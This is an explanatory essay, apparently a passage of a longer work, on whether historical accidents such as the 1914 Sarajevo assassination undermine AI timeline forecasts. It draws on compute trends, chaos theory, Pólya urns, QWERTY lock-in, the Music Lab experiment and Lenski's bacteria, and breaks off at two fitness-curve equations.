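# Historical contingency and the predictability of AI timelines

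## What is being forecast, and what contingency means

An AI timeline is a forecast, usually a probability distribution, of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated capability, such as doing most paid work as well as people do. Many timelines rest on quantities that have grown smoothly for years, especially the computing power used to train AI systems. Historians also study large outcomes that seem to have depended on small accidents. These are examples of contingency, the dependence of an outcome on earlier events that could easily have gone differently. If the arrival of advanced AI is contingent, as some wars and revolutions appear to have been, a smooth curve may be a poor guide to its date, its form, or both.

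### The archduke's car and the compute curve

A much-disputed example is the killing of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, in Sarajevo on 28 June 1914. Six assassins waited along his motorcade route. One threw a grenade, which glanced off the archduke's car and exploded under the vehicle behind. After a stop at the city hall, Franz Ferdinand insisted on visiting the injured in hospital, but his driver did not know the plan had changed. According to 1914-1918-online's *Sarajevo Incident*, the driver turned right at the Latin Bridge, as on the original route, tried to back out, and stalled in front of a delicatessen where one of the assassins, Gavrilo Princip, happened to be loitering. Princip fired twice and killed the archduke and his wife. A month later Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, and the First World War began.

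Retellings have exaggerated the coincidence. In one popular version, Princip had given up and gone to buy a sandwich. Smithsonian magazine's *The Origin of the Tale that Gavrilo Princip Was Eating a Sandwich* traces that detail to a 2003 television documentary and, before that, a burlesque novel. The delicatessen stood on the motorcade's original route, so Princip had good reason to be there. The driver's ignorance and the stalled engine were matters of chance. Chance had also spoiled the grenade attack less than an hour earlier, so it both hindered and helped the assassins that morning.

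Those who think the First World War depended on the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand point to how briefly the conditions for war lined up. Germany's generals believed they could defeat France and Russia one after the other, but only until Russia finished rearming, around 1916 or 1917. Austria-Hungary feared Serbia for its own reasons, and Russia, humiliated in an earlier Balkan crisis, was afraid to back down again. These pressures had largely separate origins and coincided for perhaps two years. On this view, the murder both hardened opinion in Vienna and removed an influential man who had been reluctant to fight, which few other events could have done. Had the archduke survived, the dangerous years might have passed in peace. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow imagines futures that could have followed in *Archduke Franz Ferdinand Lives!* According to Times Higher Education's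 review, they include a Germany without Hitler and a Russia without the Bolshevik revolution. The reviewer objects that the assassination was not wholly a chance event.

Scholars who think a great war was likely anyway start from the same closing window but draw the opposite conclusion. If German leaders believed that their chance would be gone by 1917, they had strong reason to find another occasion for war before then, and Europe had already had four serious crises since 1905. The two camps disagree about how many substitutes there were, meaning other events that could have led to such a war, and archival evidence can't settle what people would have done in 1915.

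Other historians reject inevitability without giving much weight to the car. Oxford University Press's *Almost “nothing”* (2022) argues that ministers in Vienna decided on war knowing that Russia might intervene, and that most Europeans had greeted the murder with indifference. Gordon Martel, quoted in the Los Angeles Review of Books's *The 'Inevitable' World War*, likewise blames “the choices that men made during those fateful days”. Margaret MacMillan, in Carnegie Council's *Was World War I Inevitable?*, warns that when people look back at the pressures that built up, they start to think war was bound to come. A war can therefore be avoidable, and so contingent, even if no accident caused it, because it can result from a deliberate choice that could have gone the other way.

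By contrast, the training compute of leading AI models, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, grows at a fairly regular rate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2024 estimate by Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán that it grows four- to fivefold a year. At that pace, training compute multiplies by between one million and ten million in ten years. This growth depends on thousands of decisions and events that could have gone otherwise, such as a grant that a committee nearly refused, a chip design that worked at the second attempt, or a founder who nearly took another job. If a stalled car may have changed the century, why can a straight line on a logarithmic chart predict next year's training compute?

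### Two senses of contingency

Biologists have argued about contingency for decades, and they use the word in at least two senses. *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress* (Batarseh et al., 2023) describes two. In the first, the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. In the second, called causal dependence, a later event depends on a particular earlier state.

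Sarajevo provides an example of each. If the morning started again from the steps of the city hall, with the same people in the same cars, somebody might give the driver the new route this time, and the same start would lead to a different end. The ultimatum that Austria-Hungary sent to Serbia on 23 July shows causal dependence, because that document was a response to a murder and would not have existed without one.

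The two senses affect forecasting differently. If one start can lead to several ends, even an excellent description of the present leaves more than one future possible. Causal dependence can make prediction easier, because anyone who has seen the earlier event knows something about the later one. Zion, Katz and Hershberg (2024), in *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism*, note that people confusingly use “contingency” both for an unlikely event that nobody can foresee and for an event that becomes quite likely once another has happened.

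Contingency is different from two related terms, sensitivity and path dependence. Sensitivity is how much an outcome changes when an earlier condition changes slightly. Path dependence means that early steps change the odds of later ones, so early accidents persist. For example, a company that happens to write its software for one maker's chips will find that maker's chips cheaper to adopt each time it buys more, even after everyone has forgotten why it first chose them.

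An event can also be close to certain in kind but contingent in its details. A lottery that sells enough tickets will have a winner, but nobody can predict who. Zion and colleagues found a similar pattern in five populations of bacteria that they kept without fresh food for six years. In the strains with ordinary mutation rates, about 88% of the mutations fell in stretches of DNA that had mutated in at least two of the populations. Those stretches make up less than 6% of the genome. About a third of them tended to mutate together with some other stretch, which suggests, but does not prove, that one mutation often made a later one more likely.

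A claim that something was contingent is incomplete unless it specifies the outcome. "A war that begins with Austrian guns firing on Belgrade in July 1914" could easily have failed to happen. "A war among the great powers of Europe before 1920" is a much broader description, and fewer accidents could have prevented it. Similarly, "OpenAI releases ChatGPT in November 2022" was more contingent than "a conversational AI finds a mass audience in the 2020s". Broad outcomes are safer to forecast but less useful for planning, since a ministry or a company usually wants to know whose system it will be dealing with and in which year.

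### Timing, shape and the units of measurement

For AI, the most useful distinction is between timing and shape. Timing is when a capability arrives, while shape covers how it arrives, what kind of system has it, who builds that system and under what rules. “By 2030 an AI will complete a month-long software project unaided” is a forecast of timing, and “It will be a language model, and an American company will own it” is a forecast of shape. How the capability then affects jobs, economic growth or the balance of power is a separate question, though people often treat it as part of the other two.

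A report by Sarma and colleagues, mostly drafted by machine and then checked and revised by researchers, divides the sequence into three stages: a capability exists somewhere, products and workplaces adopt it, and society measurably changes. When American factories electrified, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption, although software spreads far faster than electric motors did. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right, because they are forecasting different stages.

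Forecast dates can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median respondent gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When the question was about the full automation of labour, the median was 2116. Some of that 69-year gap reflects a real difference between having a capability and using it everywhere, but probably not all of it, because the two targets are so similar. Studying how accidents affect timelines therefore requires first fixing the definition of the target.

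Training compute is measured in operations, which are easiest to picture through hardware. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2025, cost about $30,000 and performed roughly 10^15 operations a second, according to *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI might automate the economy. A thousand of them running at full speed for a year would perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. Developers need to train a model only once, since they can copy the finished model freely, but running it uses more compute every time.

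Algorithmic progress means that developers find better methods and so need less compute to reach a fixed level of performance. The studies behind Epoch AI's model estimate that the compute needed halves every 9 to 16 months, which means efficiency improves by a factor of about 1.7 to 2.5 per year.

Effective compute combines the two quantities:

effective compute = training compute × gain from better algorithms

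Training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, and algorithmic progress multiplies that by a further 1.7 to 2.5, so effective compute grows about sevenfold to thirteenfold a year, which is close to one order of magnitude (a factor of ten). The measure is convenient but somewhat crude. Epoch AI acknowledges that it treats algorithmic progress as a single dimension, although some improvements help large models more than small ones, and that it omits the supply and quality of data.

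A threshold is the level of effective compute, or of another measure, at which a forecaster assumes that a capability appears. If the threshold for some task is 10,000 times today's level and the measure grows tenfold a year, AI reaches it in four years. Nearly all the difficulty is in estimating the threshold, because nobody can observe it before a system crosses it. There may also be more than one way to reach a capability. In an example from Epoch AI, using a hundred times more compute to run a model substitutes for using ten times more to train it. Two developers could then reach the same capability in the same year, one with a larger model and the other with a smaller model that works on each problem for longer, so the timing would be the same but the shape would differ.

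Some forecasters prefer to track what AI systems can do rather than what goes into them. One such measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate. Task length here is the time a skilled person would need, not the time the AI takes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours at a 50% success rate, meaning that it completed about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person that long.

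### Where an accident could enter a forecast

Forecasters have five main ways of reaching a date, and accidents get into each of them differently.

Trend extrapolation assumes that a measured rate of change will continue. An accident matters to this method if it changes that rate or falls within the period whose data the forecaster uses to fit the trend. The obvious hazard is a slump, which AI has had before and which Sarma and colleagues think tighter credit, a public backlash or new regulation could cause again.

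Compute-based models add a mechanism by projecting when effective compute will cross a threshold. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, which based its thresholds on estimates of the human brain's computing power, gave a median of about 2050. Epoch AI's model includes a loop in which investment buys compute, compute automates work, and the extra output pays for more investment. In such a loop, an accident that reduces early investment can also reduce later investment.

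Expert surveys collect researchers' own probabilities. An accident can affect the results by changing opinions, since respondents who have just seen a surprising release may revise their dates even if the underlying pace of progress has not changed.

Forecasting tournaments and prediction platforms reward participants for accuracy and pool their answers. The pooled date can shift quickly after a major new model, so a lucky or unlucky release can move the forecast well before the release's effect appears in any longer trend. Pooling also does not guarantee agreement. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, skilled generalist forecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about the risks from AI after months of structured discussion.

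Scenarios are written accounts of how events might unfold. An accident matters to a scenario when its writers include it in the story. They can explore a war or a theft that a fitted curve would leave out, but they usually can't give a good estimate of how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues want governments to use all AI forecasts somewhat like scenarios, as defence planners do when they prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on the odds.

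### Three positions

One answer to the puzzle is that accidents make dates unforecastable, and that the curve's smoothness so far is little assurance that it will stay smooth. Frontier AI depends on a small number of companies and chip suppliers, much as peace in 1914 depended on a few men in a few capitals. This view is most plausible for growth shocks, which change the later rate of growth, because their effect compounds. If an accident cut the growth of effective compute from tenfold to eightfold a year, then after five years effective compute would be about a third of what it would otherwise have been, and the gap would keep widening. A level shock, a one-off gain or loss that leaves the growth rate unchanged, affects a forecast far less.

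The opposing view is that accidents average out. Its defenders separate drift, the average growth rate of a trend, from noise, the random yearly departures from it, and expect drift to outweigh noise over any long period. They argue that one laboratory's good year offsets another's bad one, and that if one researcher misses an idea, another finds it eighteen months later. This is the argument about substitutes, and it looks stronger for AI than it did for Sarajevo because several well-funded companies are pursuing similar goals. The argument holds only if the accidents are numerous, small and mostly independent. A war that closed Taiwan's chip factories would not meet those conditions, because it would affect every developer at once.

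An intermediate position is that accidents affect the shape of a technology more than its timing. On this view, money and hardware bring a capability within reach at a roughly predictable time, while chance has much more influence over which company gets there, with what kind of system and under which government's rules. This would explain how both the car and the curve are possible. The view's main weakness is that shape can also affect timing. If chance settles the field on a method that improves slowly, or puts the leading laboratory under the control of a government that prefers to wait, the date changes too.

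## Theory: when small causes grow and when they cancel out

An accident can matter to an AI timeline only if its effects last or grow. Some processes multiply a small disturbance until it dominates everything else, while in others it makes little difference among thousands of similar disturbances. The mathematics of both is simple enough to work through by hand.

### Chaos on a pinball table

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculates how far ahead anyone could predict the path of a ball bouncing between three round disks. He assumes that the table is flat and frictionless and that the ball loses no speed when it bounces. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between neighbouring disks is 5 cm.

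Two balls travelling on parallel paths a tiny distance apart strike a disk at slightly different angles, because the disk is curved, and leave in slightly different directions. A ball whose path would pass a distance b from the disk's centre strikes at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. Shifting the path by a small amount db therefore changes the angle by db/(R cos θ). Reflection doubles the difference in angle, and the balls then travel at least a distance L before the next bounce. Since cos θ is never more than 1, each bounce widens the gap by a factor of at least 2L/R, which is 5 on this table.

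After N bounces the gap has grown by a factor of at least 5^N. An initial error the width of an atom, 10^-10 metres, grows by a factor of 244 million in 12 bounces and reaches 2.4 cm. That is more than a disk's radius, so one ball could hit a disk squarely while the other missed it. Better equipment can't extend the prediction much further, because under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. More thought doesn't help either, since the rules of motion are already known.

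Errors in other chaotic systems grow in the same way:

error after time t = initial error × e^(λt)

Here λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast nearby paths separate. For the pinball it is ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce. Rearranging gives the time until the error becomes too large to tolerate:

forecast horizon = (1/λ) × ln(largest tolerable error / initial error)

Better measurement extends the forecast so little because the number of foreseeable bounces grows only with the logarithm of the precision. Suppose an error of 2 cm ruins the forecast. Someone who places the ball to within a millimetre can foresee about two bounces. Compared with that, placing it a thousand times more precisely adds about four bounces, and placing it to within an atom's width, ten million times more precisely, adds ten.

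Chaotic systems do not amplify every disturbance. According to National Geographic's *The butterfly effect is a real phenomenon*, some have both regular and chaotic behaviour, and a small change may have only a limited effect. Good pinball players take advantage of the regular behaviour. Heninger points out that they catch the ball on a flipper and send it up a ramp that returns it to the flippers, which keeps it away from the disks.

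### Weather, climate and the date of a crossing

Meteorologists can forecast the weather usefully for about ten days. After that, their simulations do worse than the historical average for the place and season. That average is often a good forecast. We can predict that July in Chicago will be warmer than January, even though we can't predict whether it will rain there on a given day next July. Chaos makes the order of events within a range unpredictable, but sunlight, oceans and the composition of the atmosphere determine the range. Averages are predictable only if this range is stable. Some chaotic systems shift between patterns of behaviour, or settle into different patterns depending on how they started, which makes their averages unpredictable too.

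An AI timeline predicts when some measure will first cross a threshold. The closest climate question is when the world's average temperature will first cross one. Suppose the world warms by 0.2 °C a decade, and the weather can push a single year 0.1 °C above or below the trend. The weather can then move the crossing by about five years in either direction. That margin depends on the size of the fluctuations and the speed of the trend, so it stays modest even though the weather is chaotic.

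A forecast that a particular company will release a particular model next March is like a weather forecast. A forecast of the whole field's effective compute in 2030 is more like a climate forecast, but only if accidents don't change the trend. Physics determines how much heat carbon dioxide traps, whereas the growth of compute depends on decisions by investors, engineers and governments, which accidents can change. Climate scientists also have many decades of weather to average over, while AI has had only one history, and deep learning has dominated it for less than twenty years.

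### An urn and a sum

A Pólya urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Each time a ball is drawn at random, it is returned with another ball of the same colour. The chance that the first two draws are both red is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. The chance that both are blue is the same, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. More generally, after n draws, every number of red draws from 0 to n is equally likely. Over many draws, the red share settles towards a fixed value, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%.

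The early draws have the most influence on where the share of red settles. At the start, the expected final share is 50%. A red ball on the first draw raises it to 67%. If the urn has already grown to 51 balls of each colour, another red draw raises the expected share only to about 50.5%. Someone who first looked at the urn late in the process would see very stable shares and might well assume they had a deep cause. The Music Lab study, an experiment with an online music market, tested this kind of feedback on people.

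Suppose instead that progress is the sum of N contributions. Each is worth 1 unit on average, with a standard deviation (a typical departure from the average) of 1 unit. If the contributions are independent, their total is about N, with a standard deviation of √N. The relative error is 1/√N, which is 10% for a hundred contributions and 1% for ten thousand. Removing any one contribution barely changes the total. The random walk with drift, a common tool for forecasting technology trends, adds up shocks in this way.

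The result depends heavily on the contributions being independent. If every pair has a correlation of just 0.1, perhaps because the same investors and chip factories support them all, the relative error is 33% with a hundred contributions and still 32% with ten thousand. Concentration has a similar effect. A hundred research teams inside four equally large companies may succeed or fail with their employers. They would then behave more like four contributions than a hundred, and the relative error would be 50%.

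AI development resembles the urn wherever success makes further success easier. A company with more users earns more, buys more chips and trains a better model, which attracts more users. Students learn the method that is already popular, and engineers design chips to suit it. Where many groups work on the same problem, copy each other quickly and can make up for each other's failures, development resembles the sum.

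Both descriptions can be right if they apply to different quantities. Nobody can predict the share of red balls in a Pólya urn, but the total number of balls is certain, because it is two more than the number of draws. If the balls stand for capability and the colours for companies or methods, then it is possible to predict when AI will reach a given level of capability, but not the mix of companies or methods that will produce it. Early luck also affects the total, and therefore the timing, if some colours add more balls per draw than others.

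### Lock-in and the keyboard

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur modeled how early luck can decide which technology people use. Two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of the adopters naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each takes whichever offers the higher payoff at that moment.

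When two technologies compete and the payoff from each falls as more people use it, the one that gets ahead becomes less attractive and the other catches up. Hydroelectric power has falling payoffs because builders use the best dam sites first. Accidents in the order in which adopters arrive then cancel out, and the market splits evenly. If payoffs rise with use, for example because experience improves the design, then once one technology has a big enough lead, everyone chooses it from then on, even people who preferred the rival. Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives illustrative payoffs under which a lead of more than 20 adopters is enough. If arrivals are as random as coin tosses, such a lead takes a little over 400 adopters to appear on average. An observer who knows everyone's preferences can be sure that one technology will take the whole market, and can calculate the odds for each, but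 cannot predict which it will be.

Another of Arthur's examples illustrates how lock-in can also affect timing. Every adopter initially gets a payoff of 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B. Every ten adoptions of a technology raise its payoff, by 1 for A and by 3 for B. People who compare only current payoffs will always choose A, so this lock-in doesn't depend on chance. A reaches a payoff of 19 after 90 adoptions, but B would have reached it after 50. If 19 were the threshold for some capability, and adoptions came at a steady pace, choosing A would nearly double the wait.

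The best-known case of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes how Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys by trial and error so that the typebars would jam less often. Remington took over manufacture in 1873, but the United States still had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rival designs soon got rid of typebars, which removed the reason for the layout. Some had a more sensible keyboard, with a home row of ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

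QWERTY still became the standard, which David attributed largely to touch typing. The technique appeared in the late 1880s, and its teachers adapted it to Remington's keyboard from the beginning. Typists learned the layout most offices had, and offices bought the machines most typists could use. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, but trained typists could not easily relearn them, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. David believed the industry had standardised on the wrong system. His evidence included US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's rival keyboard paid for itself within ten days.

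*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found almost no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak. Their later article in Reason, *Typing Errors* (1996), lists flaws in the Navy study. The experimenters measured the Dvorak group's improvement from its first test to its last, but for the QWERTY group they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak himself, who owned the keyboard's patent, reportedly ran the experiment. In a more careful government test in the 1950s, ten typists needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on a Dvorak keyboard. They then improved more slowly than a matched group practising on QWERTY.

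This is a strong reply to the claim that the market settled on a bad layout, but much weaker evidence that chance played no part. Puffert, who worked on the 1985 paper as David's research assistant, notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's point about typing lessons. They suggested that rival manufacturers could have taught their own customers to type, but didn't show that any did so in the years when QWERTY became dominant. Galbraith and Kay (2025) argue in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that the layout came from creative design and an intellectual property strategy. That makes its origin less accidental, but its success could still have depended on luck.

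For forecasting, the most useful finding is that the keyboards perform so similarly. The ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put Dvorak's advantage at no more than 2 to 6%. Guessing the wrong layout would therefore have added little error to an 1880 forecast of typing speeds in the 1920s. When the alternatives are about equally good, chance can decide which form a technology takes without much effect on its timing. Nobody has pursued the alternatives to today's AI methods on a comparable scale, so it is hard to know whether they are as close in performance as the keyboards.

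### Popper and the growth of knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper had an objection to historical forecasting that does not depend on small errors growing. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* summarises the argument of his 1957 book, *The Poverty of Historicism*, in three steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge by rational methods.
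3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The argument depends on its middle step, which Popper defends by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow" (quoted in Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*). Anyone who could describe a future discovery in full would already have made it. This seems to apply directly to AI, where progress comes partly from new algorithms. If a forecaster could write down the algorithm that will matter most in 2030, developers would start using it now.

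Mises Wire replies that Popper gets his conclusion by defining "future knowledge" as what nobody knows yet. That definition doesn't rule out predicting what people will come to accept. Even if the argument were sound, it would show only that we can't foresee everything important about the future, and we could still foresee some of it. In the early twentieth century, for instance, some people predicted television without knowing how to build a set.

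A forecaster of AI can similarly reply that the rate of discovery may be predictable even when the content of the discoveries isn't. Estimates of algorithmic progress measure such a rate, and a forecaster can use them without predicting what the next improvement will be.

The strength of this reply depends on whether the capability needs many interchangeable discoveries or one particular discovery. If useful discoveries arrive at random, at an average of four a year, and a capability needs any 40 of them, the expected wait is ten years, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 years. If the capability instead needs one particular discovery, which also arrives at random with an expected wait of ten years, the standard deviation is ten years. There is an 18% chance that the discovery comes within two years and a 14% chance that it takes more than twenty. Nobody could have predicted from a count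 of physics papers in 1930 that chemists in Berlin would discover nuclear fission in December 1938.

So Popper's objection has little force when one discovery can substitute for another, but considerable force when progress depends on a single idea. It also applies when discoveries change the rate of discovery. If AI systems take over part of AI research, next year's rate depends on what researchers find this year, and extrapolating the old rate means assuming that they will find nothing that changes it.

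### Steering towards a goal

Unlike balls in an urn, people have goals, and they usually notice when a plan is going wrong. A company whose training run fails can fix the fault and start again, and one that loses a supplier can look for another.

Even fairly weak correction makes a large difference. Suppose random shocks push a project off its plan by about 1 unit every month. If nobody responds, the shocks accumulate, and after 100 months the project is typically 10 units off. If its managers close half the existing gap each month, it is typically about 1.2 units off, however long it runs. Correction can even overcome chaos. Errors on the pinball table grow fivefold per bounce, so a device that removed more than four-fifths of the error at every bounce would keep the ball on course, if it could measure and act in time.

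Liebowitz and Margolis make an economic version of this argument against Arthur. As Puffert explains it, a company that owned the better technology, B in the example above, could rescue it from a bad start by selling it below cost to attract enough adopters to improve it, then profit by raising the price. Puffert objects that the owner and the adopters would have to know the future payoffs, and with a new technology they usually don't. This objection seems right for AI too. A laboratory can recover from a failed training run because it knows what it was trying to do, but it can't pursue a better method that nobody has recognised.

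Steering also corrects delays more than it corrects good luck, because developers who fall behind try to catch up, but those who make an early breakthrough don't slow down. Strong steering therefore makes a very late arrival less likely but has little effect on the chance of a very early one. All this assumes that the people with influence want the same thing. If some governments try to hasten advanced AI and others try to prevent it, the date depends on who prevails, which small events may decide.

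### Predictable endpoints with unpredictable dates

A real pinball table slopes, so the ball will eventually roll past the flippers and out of play, even though nobody can predict its path between the disks for more than a dozen bounces. Similarly, one technology is sure to win in Arthur's model, but nobody can say when.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take a similar view of AI. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. On the book's web page *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, they accept that a trend that has been a straight line for years often stays straight for another year or two. But nobody knows, they say, what level of the trend corresponds to an ability that matters. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, may improve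 smoothly, but nobody can use it to predict how well the model will play chess. They therefore regard dates as hard to predict and confine the book to predictions they consider easy.

Their main easy call concerns what would follow if somebody built such an AI, so it could be correct whether that happened in 2028 or 2080. People sometimes reason the same way about arrival itself, saying that somebody will build advanced AI sooner or later. Suppose advanced AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year until it does. It then has a 40% chance of arriving within ten years and a 92% chance within fifty. Over a long enough period arrival is almost certain, but the date remains very uncertain.

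This conclusion holds only if the yearly chance does not fall too quickly. If it started at 5% and halved every year, because funding ran out or governments imposed a lasting ban, the probability that advanced AI ever arrived would be only about 10%. The pinball is sure to drain because the table always slopes toward the drain and the ball cannot come to rest anywhere else. To be equally confident about AI, a forecaster would have to show that the commercial and military reasons for building it will persist, and that no war, ban or technical barrier could stop it permanently. A prediction without a date is also difficult to test, because the forecaster can always say that the event is still to come.

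## Experiments and natural experiments on the effect of accidents

History runs only once, which makes it hard to tell luck from merit. Eight publishers rejected the first Harry Potter book before it sold millions of copies, and we can't tell from its sales whether it succeeded because it was what readers wanted or because it got lucky. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, describe a test that would involve rewinding the world to the day the book came out, rerunning history several times, and counting the runs in which it becomes a hit. Nobody can do this with Harry Potter or with AI, but researchers have done it with obscure songs and with bacteria, and two economists found a rough equivalent in the record of assassination attempts on national leaders.

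### Eight histories of one music market

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up a website called Music Lab, where visitors could listen to 48 songs, rate them and download any they liked. Over five months 14,341 people took part, most of them young Americans. The songs had to be unfamiliar, so the researchers left out bands that had toured widely and showed their list to a student radio DJ and a music editor, neither of whom recognised anything on it. Participants' own reports of which bands they knew would have been unreliable, since about 14% said they had heard of Peter on Fire, a band that did not exist.

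The site randomly assigned each visitor to one of nine groups. Members of one group saw only the names of the bands and songs. Members of the other eight, which the researchers called worlds, also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads and visitors couldn't see the counts from other worlds, so there were eight separate histories of the same market. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with new participants the second time. In the first version, each visitor saw the songs in a grid, in random order. In the second, visitors to the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, which made popularity much harder to ignore.

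To measure inequality, Salganik and colleagues used the Gini coefficient. It takes the average gap in market share between two songs and rescales it to run from 0, when all songs do equally well, to 1, the greatest possible inequality. Their measure of unpredictability follows one song across the worlds:

unpredictability of a song = average difference in its market share between two worlds

If a song took 10% of the downloads in one world and 4% in another, that pair of worlds would contribute 6 percentage points. Eight worlds make 28 pairs, and averaging over the pairs and then over the 48 songs gives a figure for the whole market. Some difference would appear even if nobody influenced anybody, because two groups of people never have exactly the same tastes. Each world had about 700 participants, so Salganik and colleagues put about 1,400 into the group without download counts. To measure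 this difference, they randomly split that group into two halves 1,000 times and compared the halves each time.

In both versions, market shares were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group without counts. A song's market share also varied more between worlds than between random halves of that group. Sampling luck alone would produce gaps that large less than one time in a hundred. Inequality and unpredictability were both higher in the second version, which listed the popular songs first.

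Quality still mattered. The researchers measured it by how well a song did among people who could not see the counts. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Market share was hardest to predict for the best songs, since a good song might do fairly well or dominate the market. Rank was hardest to predict for songs in the middle, probably because their shares were so close that a few downloads could move a song up or down many places.

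Total downloads were much steadier. In the first version, people who could see the counts downloaded an average of 1.2 songs each, and people who could not downloaded 1.1. In the second version, the averages were 1.4 and 1.5. Seeing what others had chosen therefore had a large effect on which songs people downloaded but no consistent effect on how many. This resembles the Pólya urn, where the number of balls is known in advance but the mix of colours depends on chance.

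The comparison between the two versions is weaker than the comparisons within each. About 36% of participants in the first version were female, compared with 74% in the second, because the researchers recruited them from different parts of a website for teenagers. Sorting the songs also changed two things at once, since a song at the top of a column is easier to click on even if nobody cares that it is popular. But the main finding doesn't depend on this comparison, and Salganik and Watts later obtained similar results from 2,930 people with quite different backgrounds and tastes.

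Salganik and colleagues suspect that social influence is far stronger in real markets, which have advertising, critics and friends who talk to each other. They also suggest why experts are so bad at picking hits. MCA Records spent $2.2 million on the singer Carly Hennessy's first album, which sold 378 copies in three months. If success depends partly on who happens to choose first, better taste or more market research would have helped MCA only up to a point. Yet people inside any one world would see much agreement about which songs were best, and could easily conclude that the winners had been obvious all along.

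Luck could divide users among similar AI products in much the same way. But songs, unlike AI products, do not get better as they become more popular. Music Lab therefore provides no evidence about how fast products improve, which AI timelines depend on.

### Turning the chart upside down

In the first experiments, participants saw the real download counts. For *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), a follow-up with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts reversed the displayed popularity ranking partway through, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false ranking came true over time, because people downloaded the songs that seemed popular.

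The inversion did not last for the market as a whole, partly because the very best songs eventually recovered. But it weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, and people downloaded fewer songs overall. Ordinary luck in the first experiments had changed which songs won without much effect on total downloads, whereas this distortion deliberately pushed the worst songs to the top. As with the keyboards, accidents leave the total largely unaffected only when they decide between reasonably good options.

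*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* suggests why such mistakes might not be permanent. Many people may choose whatever is most popular, while a substantial number choose what is best instead. Each independent choice gives later people a reason to do the same, so a superior option can grow from a small minority to take the lead.

Whether this happens depends on how the others copy. Suppose that 20% of people always pick the better of two options, and everyone else copies one earlier person at random. If the better option received only 10 of the first 100 choices, its expected share reaches half after about 1,800 more. If half the people choose independently, it takes only about 220. If the copiers instead all pick whichever option is currently ahead, and 20% of people choose independently, the better option gets only 20% of new choices and never catches up. It can overtake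 only if more than half of people choose independently.

An early accident can therefore cause a delay even when the market corrects itself, and the length of the delay depends on how many people judge for themselves. With a technology, those people also need the resources to act on their judgement. Music Lab's visitors could try an unpopular song in a few minutes, while a team that wants to test an unpopular approach to AI at full scale may need a great deal of computing power.

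### Twelve flasks of bacteria

In February 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single ancestral strain. Every day, his laboratory moved 1% of each population into a flask of fresh broth containing a little glucose, where the bacteria multiplied a hundredfold before running out of food. That takes between six and seven doublings, so the populations went through about 500 generations every 75 days. The laboratory froze samples every 500 generations and could later revive the bacteria in them.

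Researchers measure progress directly by reviving ancestral bacteria, putting them in the same flask as their evolved descendants for a day, and comparing how fast each grows. The evolved strain's relative fitness is its growth rate divided by its ancestor's. In all twelve populations, fitness rose quickly at first and then more slowly, along similar curves. After 50,000 generations, the evolved bacteria grew about 70% faster than their ancestors on average.

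The populations started out identical and lived in the same environment, but mutations arose independently in each flask. Their curves stayed close together largely because there were so many ways to improve. Billions of mutations arose in each population, so one that missed a useful change could soon acquire another. Some accidents did affect the pace. Several populations acquired defects in DNA repair that greatly raised their mutation rates, and these populations tended to adapt somewhat faster. In forecasting terms, this was a growth shock, but a modest one, because each further improvement brought a smaller gain.

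Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations*, asked whether early fitness data could have predicted later fitness. They compared two curves, in which w is relative fitness, t is the number of generations, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each curve:

hyperbola: w = 1 + at/(t + b)

power law: w = (bt + 1)^a

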